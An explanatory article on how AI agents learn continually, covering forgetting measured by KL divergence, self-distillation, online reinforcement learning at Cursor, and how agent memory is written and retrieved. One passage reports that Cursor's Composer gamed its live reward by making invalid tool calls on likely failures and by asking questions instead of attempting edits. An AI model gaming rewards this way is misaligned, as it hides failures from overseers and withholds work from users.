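The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where π₀(y|x) and π(y|x) are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer y for prompt x, averaged over the new task's prompts. A developer can calculate this without any of the old data.

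The idea was tested thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. The network was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an image of an even digit. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when the changes were weighted by importance, as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

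On-policy training changes a model less than supervised training because it reinforces answers the model already gives. Suppose any even answer counts as correct, and a network shown a picture of a 4 answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "9" 20%. Rewarding correct answers eliminates "9" and keeps the ratio of "4" to "8", so they rise to 75% and 25%. Supervised training with the label "2" instead pushes the network towards an answer it never gave. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the successful solution closest to the starting model.

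Reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting beyond keeping the KL divergence small. When researchers used supervised training on labels chosen to solve the even-or-odd task with the smallest possible divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They do not know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

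Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a deployed agent sometimes gives. If the agent never guesses that a column is in cents, it can't earn a reward for that guess. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets around this without a defined reward by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's worked answer in its context window, while the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights so that its prediction at each token moves closer to the teacher's.

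With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, while under supervised finetuning each skill declined as soon as training moved on. They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training:

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
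|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised finetuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The last row matters for the choice between weights and written memory because a frozen model that read the right article did slightly better than the best training method, although the test always gave it the right article. Self-distillation left some forgetting, and it took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised finetuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in context, so a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with supervised finetuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better.

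In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues reported a more serious problem in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. Self-distillation lowered the scores of all five models they tested, each of which reasons at length before answering. They gave the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems and tested the students on competition problems, with up to 38,912 tokens per answer. The smallest model's average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected model lost 0.8 points.

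They attribute the loss to the teacher already having the solution, which leaves it little need to reconsider. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often mark the points where a reasoning model reconsiders, and a teacher with the solution makes them less likely, so the student learns to use them less. The student learns to reason as briefly as the teacher but lacks the solution that made brief reasoning sufficient. The loss appeared mainly when the models could reason at length, and students with a short limit often did as well as before or better. The smallest model improved when a larger teacher trained it without the solution, but got worse when the same teacher had the solution.

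Shenfeld and colleagues had reported that a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while its answers became 9% shorter. This is compatible with the competition mathematics result if medical questions need less backtracking, but neither paper tests this. Agents often work on long tasks with many wrong turns, so the mathematics result is the more worrying one for them.

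### Networks that learn as they read

Test-time training lets some of a network's weights change while it processes its input. In the Titans family of models from Google, a small network inside the larger one serves as a memory. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and adjusts the memory M so that k will retrieve v. In the simplest version, where M is a matrix, the update is

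M ← M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

This is gradient descent on the memory's error, so storing a new item can disturb older items whose keys overlap with its own, just as overlapping inputs caused forgetting in the two-weight network. Dorovatas and colleagues note more generally that a continually updated memory module moves catastrophic forgetting to a different part of the system.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes spreading memory over blocks that update at different rates. The paper describes an ordinary language model as having only the fastest and slowest rates. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, and its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its knowledge, never change after training. The paper instead chains feed-forward blocks so that block ℓ updates once every C_ℓ tokens, using gradients accumulated since its last update. If a fast block loses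 something, a slower one may still hold it. The proposed architecture, Hope, combines these blocks with a Titans-style memory that also learns to adjust its own update rule.

To test the blocks in existing models, the researchers converted two Llama 3 models and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The converted models beat EWC and ordinary in-context learning at sorting text into categories that were introduced a few at a time. The researchers also had models study two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translate both into English. With in-context learning, translation quality fell almost to its level before the model had studied either language. A version with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as in-context learning does when the model studies only one language.

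A Hope model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch, averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a comparable standard model. It was much worse at finding exact details. In a test of retrieving one of several similar items from 16,000 tokens of text, the standard model scored 61.4% and Hope 14.8%. A Hope variant that kept standard attention scored 60.8%, so the drop comes from replacing attention and does not seem to come from the slower blocks.

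This kind of learning does not necessarily last beyond a session. In one design that Behrouz and colleagues describe, the faster blocks return to their starting values when the context ends, so the model loses what it learned from that context. If a developer kept the changes instead, each user would gradually end up with a different model.

### Products that update their weights from live use

Throughout the day, Cursor releases new versions of Tab, the autocomplete model that learns from which edits users accept. One cycle takes one and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*. The training encourages the model to make a suggestion only when it is likely enough to be accepted. One way to do this is to give 1 − p points for an accepted suggestion, −p for a rejected one and zero for silence, so that a suggestion has a positive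 expected score only if its chance of acceptance exceeds p. Cursor says the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor then extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, post from March 2026) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version only if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycles are so short, the data comes from the model that Cursor is about to update, which keeps the training on-policy or nearly so.

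In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The post does not report how the updates affected abilities that Cursor's users seldom need.

Training on live rewards also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad scores. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward. A failure that did not affect a metric they already tracked would have been harder to catch.

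Few companies get as much feedback as Cursor, or get it as quickly. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches, which Cursor gets from a very large number of users. Cursor also learns within an hour or so whether someone liked an edit, while an agent that plans a marketing campaign might wait months for a clear result. Even with enough data, developers have reasons to keep weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's news service that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", because customers expect what worked yesterday to work today. He added that a model that behaves differently for different users raises security problems. Safety testers also rely on a fixed version, which they don't have if the model changes every five hours.

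Cursor's updates go into models that many customers share, so the models mostly learn what programmers in general want. One customer's discovery that its "amount" column is in cents would be a tiny part of the billions of tokens in a training cycle. The company said in March that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

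## How an agent turns experience into stored memory

If an agent's model is frozen, the agent can carry forward only what it or its harness writes down. After an attempt at a task, the harness gives a model the trajectory and any feedback on the result, and the model writes an entry for use in later sessions. Researchers have tried many forms of entry, but determining whether the attempt succeeded has proved harder than writing the entry.

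### Forms of memory entry

The discovery that the "amount" column is in cents could go into memory in at least five forms.

| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The question about March, the query, the total of 48,210,000, the check of order 1043 against its invoice and the corrected answer, all word for word |
| Factual note | "orders.amount is in cents." |
| Lesson | "Before reporting a total from an unfamiliar column, find a document that shows its units." |
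| Workflow | "1. Add up amount for the period. 2. Divide by 100. 3. Compare one row with its invoice. 4. Report the total in dollars." |
| Executable skill | `def revenue(start, end): return total("orders.amount", start, end) / 100` |

The factual note helps only with this column. The lesson would also help with a weight column in grams, but the agent has to work out how to apply it. The skill does the division every time, even when the model would have left it out. If the company later converts its table to dollars, the skill will return totals a hundred times too small, and unlike the workflow, it has no check that would reveal the error. The raw trajectory is the longest entry and the only one a model could use to recreate the other four.

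Some products therefore keep more than one form. The memory service described in Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* uses a model to pick out items from a conversation and label each as a fact, an event, an instruction or a short-lived task. It checks for duplicates before storing the items. A new fact replaces an older one on the same topic in search results, but the service keeps the old version, along with the original messages.

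### The write loop

Most systems run some version of this loop:

1. Read the entries that seem relevant to the task.
2. Attempt the task and record the trajectory.
3. Get feedback on the result.
4. Ask a model to write an entry from the trajectory and the feedback.
5. Check the entry and compare it with what the store already holds.
6. Add it, merge it or discard it, and move on to the next task.

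The practice of turning experience into stored memory developed through four methods reviewed in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026). In Reflexion (2023), an agent described in words what had gone wrong and used the description to do better on the same task. Voyager (2023) let an agent in the video game Minecraft save working programs as skills and call them later. ExpeL (2023) gathered attempts in a training phase and extracted lessons that the agent could reuse. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) turned successful trajectories into workflows.

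*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from failures as well as successes. After every task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, then extracts a strategy from a success or a warning from a failure. The harness simply adds the result to the store as an entry with a title, a one-sentence description and a short account of the strategy or pitfall. The researchers compared this method with two other kinds of memory on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed.

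| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Raw trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Strategies and warnings (ReasoningBank) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Part of the advantage comes from learning from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% with strategies from successes alone and 49.7% when ReasoningBank also used failures. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense because an agent that follows a workflow copied from a failed attempt is likely to fail again, while a warning can help it avoid the mistake. Running each task five times and comparing the attempts before writing to memory improved ReasoningBank further, to 51.8% across all the tasks.

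*ReasoningBank* leaves open what to do when entries accumulate and overlap. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, treats the memory as a playbook and divides updates among three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from what went right and wrong, and a Curator turns these into short additions. Ordinary code then merges the additions into the playbook, because a language model that rewrote the whole playbook to add one lesson might drop others.

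### How a frozen model's behaviour changes

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, give a formula for what such a memory does. An agent's policy, π, is the probability that it takes action a when faced with task x. If M is its store of skills,

π(a | x, M) = Σ_c μ(c | x, M) p(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over every skill c in M, μ is the probability that the system retrieves that skill, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading it. Writing to memory never changes p. It changes the set of skills that the model might read, and so how often the model takes each action.

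In the sales database, suppose that the agent has only a general skill for database queries, with which the model remembers to divide by 100 in 10% of its attempts. The agent then writes a skill for revenue questions, with which the model divides 95% of the time. If the system retrieves the new skill in 80% of cases and the old one in the rest, the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%

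although the model responds to each skill exactly as before. The formula also exposes a limit. If the model cannot carry out an instruction, p stays low however good the entry is and however reliably the system finds it.

In Memento-Skills, each skill is a folder containing instructions and often program code. The system tracks how often each skill leads to success. When an attempt fails, a model reads the record of the attempt, picks the skill most responsible and edits it. If that skill has failed too often, the system writes a new one instead. It then tests the changed skill on a case created for the purpose and restores the old version if the test fails.

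Zhou and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The agent practised on 788 questions and then answered 342 new ones. It got 38.7% right, compared with 17.9% for a version that retrieved skills but never improved them. The agent's library grew from 5 skills to 235. On GAIA, a set of practical research questions, the equivalent scores were 66.0% and 52.3%. The gain was smaller because the questions were so varied that the agent never used most of its learned skills in the final test.

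The paper also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, this kind of loop converges to the way of retrieving skills that earns the most reward. But during practice the reward came from a judge that had the correct answers, and deployed agents seldom have such a judge.

### Who decides that an attempt succeeded?

The same trajectory can yield a good lesson or a bad one, depending on the feedback. Suppose the sales agent reports $48.2 million without looking at an invoice. The trajectory contains a valid query, a plausible total and a clear reply. If a judge reads it and marks the attempt as a success, the agent will store "for monthly revenue, add up amount" as a strategy that works.

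ReasoningBank is exposed to this problem because its judge has no correct answers to check against. On the shopping tasks, it judged 72.7% of the attempts correctly. To measure the effect of its mistakes, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that gave the wrong verdict at random. The agent did about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with a perfect one. This suggests that random mistakes in that range matter little, but a real judge may make the same mistake on every question of a certain kind, as it would with the cents column, and the simulation did not test for that.

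Developers can instead write down what counts as success. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes a grader on Anthropic's platform for hosted agents that checks an agent's output against a developer's criteria. The grader works in a separate context window so that the agent's reasoning does not influence it. If the output falls short, the grader lists the gaps and the agent tries again, up to three times by default. One sample criterion is that a file contains a price column with numerical values, so a column in cents would pass.

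Anthropic also tested memory with much better feedback, on database questions similar to the invented example. Each question began a new session. After answering, the agent received the correct answer and could write notes. According to a Korean account of the study, 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833.

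### A verdict compared with a correction

Few users will supply a full answer after every question. Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback that many companies already collect: simple judgments of whether the agent succeeded, such as a customer's confirmation that a problem is solved, and corrections, such as an expert's account of what the agent should have done.

Their tasks came from the banking section of the benchmark τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, which it could search whether or not it had memory. Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through all 97 tasks four times, completing one round before starting the next.

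The harness let the agent write to memory only after a conversation had ended and the verdict was known, so that it could not save a confident guess halfway through. After a success, the agent wrote a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". After a failure, if it had only the verdict, it could write only what to avoid. For the sales database, that would be "WHEN someone asks for monthly revenue do NOT report the plain sum of amount", which rules out one answer but doesn't give the right one. With a correction, it could also add "THEN divide the sum by 100". The harness rejected rules based on corrections if they left out a decisive detail, such as a product name or an amount.

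| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

The agents learned more from corrections than from verdicts. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved five of these at least once with verdicts, and 22 with corrections. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of memory, because Tablan and colleagues chose the 84 tasks based on the no-memory agent's failures, and that agent might have solved some of them by luck in another run. In their task-by-task results, the agent with corrections solved three of the 22 on its first attempt, before it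 had a lesson about them. There were only four tasks that it failed the first time and then solved on all three later attempts.

Mistral Large also repeated its successes less reliably when given corrections than when given verdicts. One possible reason is that verdicts mostly preserved solutions the agent had found by itself, while corrections gave it solutions to harder tasks, and it could not always carry those solutions out.

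Since the tasks were the same in every round, the agents may have been memorising answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customers behaved differently each time, and that each model also improved when it read the other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of its attempts with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. But the test of swapped notes used the same 97 tasks, so notes that only listed answers would also have helped.

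The first round is a better test of whether the lessons were general. By the last tasks of that round, an agent's memory held lessons from most of the others. Yet Mistral Large solved six first-round tasks without memory, five with verdicts and nine with corrections, and these differences are small enough to be chance. The lessons helped when a task was repeated, but there is little sign that they helped with new tasks. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each banking task depends on its own rule, and GAIA's varied questions caused a similar problem for Memento-Skills.

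The feedback in this study was also always correct, which a company cannot expect from its customers. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Choosing what to record

Even with perfect feedback, an agent does not know which details it will need again. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, calls every note "a prediction that something will matter later" and advises storing what is hard to rediscover. By this rule, the sales agent should record that the column is in cents, which it needed an invoice to discover, but not the column's name, which it can see whenever it opens the database.

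Lorica's advice draws on Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which compared two models playing Pokémon Red, a video game in which a player explores a large map and earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder where it could write notes and read them later. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports how the models used their folders over about 10,000 steps.

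Claude Sonnet 3.7 recorded almost everything, often with a separate file for each battle, item or character. It ended with nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files and 225 folders, and had won one badge. The game kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. It recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, which it could read off the screen.

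The runs illustrate Lorica's advice well, but they do not show that shorter notes won the badges. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described one game per model, which is not a statistical comparison. Chance can greatly affect the result over 10,000 steps, and so can the software around the model. Landymore reports in *Watching One of the World's Most Advanced AIs Try to Beat Pokémon* that Sonnet 3.7 had already won three badges in a public stream in 2025. There it had a tool for planning routes and could read its coordinates from the game's memory.

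The main problem is that Fable 5 is a much stronger model, and more games would not solve it. Fable 5 might have won more badges with no notes at all, or with Sonnet 3.7's. *on getting unstuck* attributes Claude's progress at Pokémon to gradual improvement in several abilities, including spatial reasoning and memory. Fable 5 may also have known the game better beforehand. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that when Fable 5 played FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, it wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game had shown it. A strong player may also need fewer notes, so the short notes could be a result of skill rather than its cause.

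To isolate the effect of note-taking, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only the notes. They could have Fable 5 play many games with instructions to record everything and many more with instructions to be selective, or start it with a copy of Sonnet 3.7's folder. Another Anthropic experiment comes closer. Qubit reports that the more advanced Claude models did better when researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them choose what to write.

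An agent could also avoid the choice by keeping everything and searching it when needed. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that agents searching their own logs beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. With strong models, reorganising the logs into notes between sessions added no benefit. But theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that letting agents search old transcripts did not help on software tasks, provided they had other sources of context. He had expected it to help, and his company had built a product around it.

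The two results may be compatible. Many memory benchmarks test recall of a fact from an earlier conversation, which a complete log contains. A programming agent can read the current code, which already includes the outcome of earlier work, so the transcript mainly adds the discarded attempts. The sales agent falls between these cases. Its database does not show that the amounts are in cents, but the agent could find this in an old transcript if it looked.

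## How stored memory is retrieved and used

Most memory stores grow too large to load whole, so the harness or the agent has to choose a few entries to put into the context window. If the entry the agent needs is left out, the agent behaves as if it had never learned what that entry contains.

### From a task to a few entries

The usual read step works like this:

1. The harness turns the current task into a query.
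2. It scores every entry in the store by how well it matches the query.
3. It puts the k highest-scoring entries into the context window, where k is a small number that the developer has set.
4. The model reads them along with the task, and may or may not act on them.

With an ordinary search engine, a person types the query and judges the results. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that a memory system has to build the query from the agent's current state, and that a model reads the results.

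Many systems score entries with an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the entry's vector m:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Cosine similarity compares the embedding vectors of the query and a stored entry. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Keyword scoring, the older method, counts the words that the query and the entry share and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding an exact name such as "orders.amount", while embeddings can match "revenue" with "sales".

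Other designs don't use a ranked search. A harness can load the same notes at the start of every session, which works while there are only a few. It can also let the agent search for what it needs. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a memory tool that gives Claude a directory of files to read and edit as it works. Graph memories store links between entries, so an agent with a question about the "orders" table can follow them to its columns and then to their units.

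Developers can also train the retrieval policy. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes systems that rank entries by how much they have contributed to past successes, rather than by similarity as ordinary systems do. In *EpiCon*, by Zeng, Hua and colleagues, a small trained model arranges lessons in a tree and retrieves them for new problems. Average scores over 11 benchmarks rose by 1.7 to 4.9 points compared with no memory, though a second trained model, which refines the lessons, also contributed to the gain.

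### Forgetting a note that is still there

Suppose the sales agent has stored the note about cents, and its harness loads the top three entries. The agent also saves each monthly total it reports. Each month someone asks, "What was last month's revenue?" The scores below are invented.

| Entry | Score | Rank in May | Rank in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue for June: $530,900." | 0.85 | – | 1 |
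| "Revenue for May: $498,300." | 0.84 | – | 2 |
| "Revenue for April: $511,700." | 0.83 | – | 3 |
| "Revenue for March: $482,100." | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| "orders.amount is in cents." | 0.74 | 2 | 5 |
| "Finance wants revenue figures by the fifth." | 0.69 | 3 | 6 |

In May the harness loads the cents note, and the agent divides by 100. By August three near-duplicates have pushed the note down to fifth. The note is still stored with the same text and score, but the harness now loads only old totals, so the agent may report a figure a hundred times too large. The model might detect the jump from earlier months, but nothing in its context would explain it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Raising k to five would bring the note back for only one month, until the record for July pushed it down again.

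Training a neural network on a new task can worsen its performance on an old one when their inputs overlap. A memory store has a related form of interference, in which new entries leave the old ones intact but compete with them for the k places in the search results. The most similar entries compete hardest. This interference is easier to undo than the damage to a network, because removing the duplicates immediately makes the old note retrievable again.

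Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested memory retrieval in 50 travel-planning scenarios. In each, the agent had to act on a valid update that had replaced an earlier state. They added eight more entries of various kinds to the memory, retrieved the top three entries and recorded whether the update was among them.

| Eight added entries | Keyword search: update found | Right if found | Right overall | Embedding search: update found | Right if found | Right overall |
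|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 84% | 84% | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 66% |
| Repeated history | 66% | 76% | 50% | 48% | 79% | 38% |
| Conflicting values | 34% | 100% | 34% | 54% | 74% | 40% |

The overall figure is the product of the other two. With keyword search and conflicting values, the model answered correctly whenever it received the update, so all its errors came from the search failing to find it. With embedding search, the model also made mistakes when it had received the update.

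The size of the memory store mattered much less than its contents. When Ding and colleagues added background noise to grow the store from 3 entries to 135, the share of updates that the agent adopted fell only from 51% to 45.5%. Neither keyword search nor embedding search was always safer, but on four other data sets, accumulating outdated values lowered adoption by 72 to 94 percentage points with keyword search and by only 4 to 12 with embeddings.

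In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of competing entries on recall from the effect of age. People's recall falls roughly in proportion to t^(−b), where t is the time since learning and b is about 0.5. The researchers simulated 1,000 facts spread over 30 days and lowered the scores of older entries. With no competing entries, b was about 0.009, which is almost no forgetting. With 10,000 competitors and the same age penalty, b was 0.46, close to the human value. In one small embedding model, retrieval collapsed once each fact had at least 20 competitors from the same article.

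They trace this to how embedding models use their dimensions. The three models they examined produce vectors of 384 to 1,024 numbers, but nearly all the variation between texts lies in about 16 directions, so the vectors for similar texts crowd together. They add that systems with keyword filters or a second round of ranking may behave differently.

### Four places where memory can fail

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path from a stored experience to a better result into four gates. For the cents note they are:

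- Preservation: the note is still in the store.
- Access: the harness loads it when someone asks about revenue.
- Utilisation: the model divides by 100.
- Effect: the answer is better for it, which it would not be if the company had since converted the column to dollars.

The paper hypothesizes that the least reliable gate limits the result, so improving an earlier gate may not improve the result. For instance, a larger store preserves more entries but can make each one harder to retrieve.

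*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) shows a clear case of an agent failing to access what it had stored. In this benchmark, an agent must work out the hidden rules of 25 grid puzzles, which keep returning with new grids. The agent can request demonstrations of a rule, but both demonstrations and wrong answers use up its budget. The model GLM-5.3 Flash, running in a harness called prime-agent, saved 106 entries and had a written rule for every puzzle. But at the start of each attempt, the harness showed it at most six entries, cut each off after a few lines, and selected them without information about which puzzle was coming.

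When a puzzle returned, the store already held an entry for it in 154 of 175 cases, but the harness showed that entry in only 40 of those 154.

| | Returns | Demonstrations bought, average | Budget spent | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stored and shown | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 |
| Rule stored but not shown | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 |
| Memory wiped before each attempt | 175 | 2.29 | 24.7% | – |

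When the harness did not show the rule, the agent requested almost as many demonstrations as it did with no memory. The harness did not choose entries at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the puzzles that had entries shown and those that did not. Even with the rule in view, the agent requested nearly one demonstration per puzzle. Lenton and colleagues note that when a rule ends by telling the agent to check it against a demonstration, following the rule uses the request it was meant to save.

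With the model GPT-6 Luna, another harness, hermes-agent, loaded at least one skill on nearly every return. However, the skills mostly held general advice and did not measurably reduce what the agent spent.

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, sometimes failed to use what it retrieved from the notes and programs that GLM had written for it. In 22 of the last 50 puzzles, Qwen opened a correct program before buying a demonstration. Running the program would have solved the puzzle without one, but Qwen solved only 14 of the 22 this way. In two of the other eight, it made a mistake when retyping the grid.

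Stored memory can also make an agent perform worse. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports a test in which the memory system Mem0 was given the same 50 questions repeatedly as it processed more training dialogues. Compared with a reset baseline, memory raised the score by 7.1 points after 64 dialogues, but lowered it by 10.4 points after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. The store had not run out of space, and periodic consolidation roughly halved its size without making the final effect positive. The test does not show whether the system retrieved the wrong entries or the model misused the right ones.

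### How much should the model read?

Loading more entries makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also leaves the model with more to sort through. The same paper tested plain search over saved conversations with reading limits of 512 and 2,048 tokens. On questions about long dialogues, the higher limit added 0.9 points to the score when the system had kept an eighth of the history, and 3.8 points when it had kept everything. On a second test, with the full history, the higher limit raised accuracy from 35% to 44%.

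These are small amounts of text for a current model. The paper also cites earlier work in which performance dropped sharply with longer inputs, well before the context window was full, depending on where the evidence appeared and how hard the task was. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automatically clearing old tool results from the context improved performance on an internal test of search tasks by 29%, or by 39% when combined with its memory tool. Part of that gain may come from not running out of room, since in a separate test of 100-turn web searches, clearing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed because the context filled up.

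Extra tools can cause similar problems. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually adds tools, skills and specialist agents to a harness while keeping the model's weights fixed. Agents began to fail tasks they had solved before, and in the worst case scores on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%.

With a long enough context window, an agent wouldn't have to look up stored files, because the harness could load the whole store. Lenton and colleagues tested this by putting all 71 files that GLM had saved, about 89,000 tokens, into every request to Qwen. On new versions of familiar puzzles, this cut Qwen's spending by 64% compared with having no memory, while leaving Qwen to look up the files itself cut spending by 34%. They also had GLM write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most. The letter was 1,784 tokens long and cut spending by only 25%.

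For this store, loading everything worked better than searching or selecting. The conditions were favourable because each puzzle had an identifier that pointed to the one program it needed, and the store covered only 25 puzzles. At the same number of tokens per puzzle, about 280 puzzles would fill a million-token context window, and the agent would have to process all of it on every request.

### What one vector per entry cannot do

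Larger stores therefore still need search, and search with a single vector per entry has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n entries with vectors of d numbers, all of length 1. Suppose that for every possible set of k entries, some query scores all k above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. Then

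C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is short. Any two sets differ, and the margin forces their queries to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, yet all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls.

With γ = 0.1, a system needs embeddings with at least 52 dimensions to be able to return any set of 10 entries from a million, at least 425 for any set of 100, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. The real requirement is higher than these minimums. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the formula gives 4 dimensions, but even vectors fitted directly to the right answers needed more than 18.

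An agent that loads three notes out of 10,000 is far from this limit, since the formula requires only 11 dimensions. It is also unlikely to need every possible combination. The limit matters more for requests that need many entries with little in common, such as a request for every table whose units have changed since April. In a related empirical result, *MINTEval* (2026) found that questions that depend on a single entry were less sensitive to the choice of embedding model and the number of documents retrieved.

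Weller and colleagues also built a test with questions as simple as "Who likes apples?", and leading embedding models failed it. Their proof does not cover systems that store several vectors per entry, or that use a model to process the query and an entry together and score the match.

### Better indexes and searches by the agent

As one remedy, Ding and colleagues trained a small program to decide case by case how much weight to give keyword and embedding scores, using signs such as how many near-duplicates the search returned. When they added examples of interference to its training, the agent's success on updates surrounded by conflicting entries rose from 39% to 69% in the travel scenarios. The search still often returned outdated entries alongside the right one. A program trained with one embedding model also did not help with three others until the researchers retrained it.

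A memory system can also put related facts together before anyone asks for them. Lorica describes an experiment on company mergers in which each answer had to combine facts from several files. With search alone, the answers met 73% of the grading criteria, and a structured wiki raised that to 87%. Such structures take computation to maintain and can become larger than the documents they summarise.

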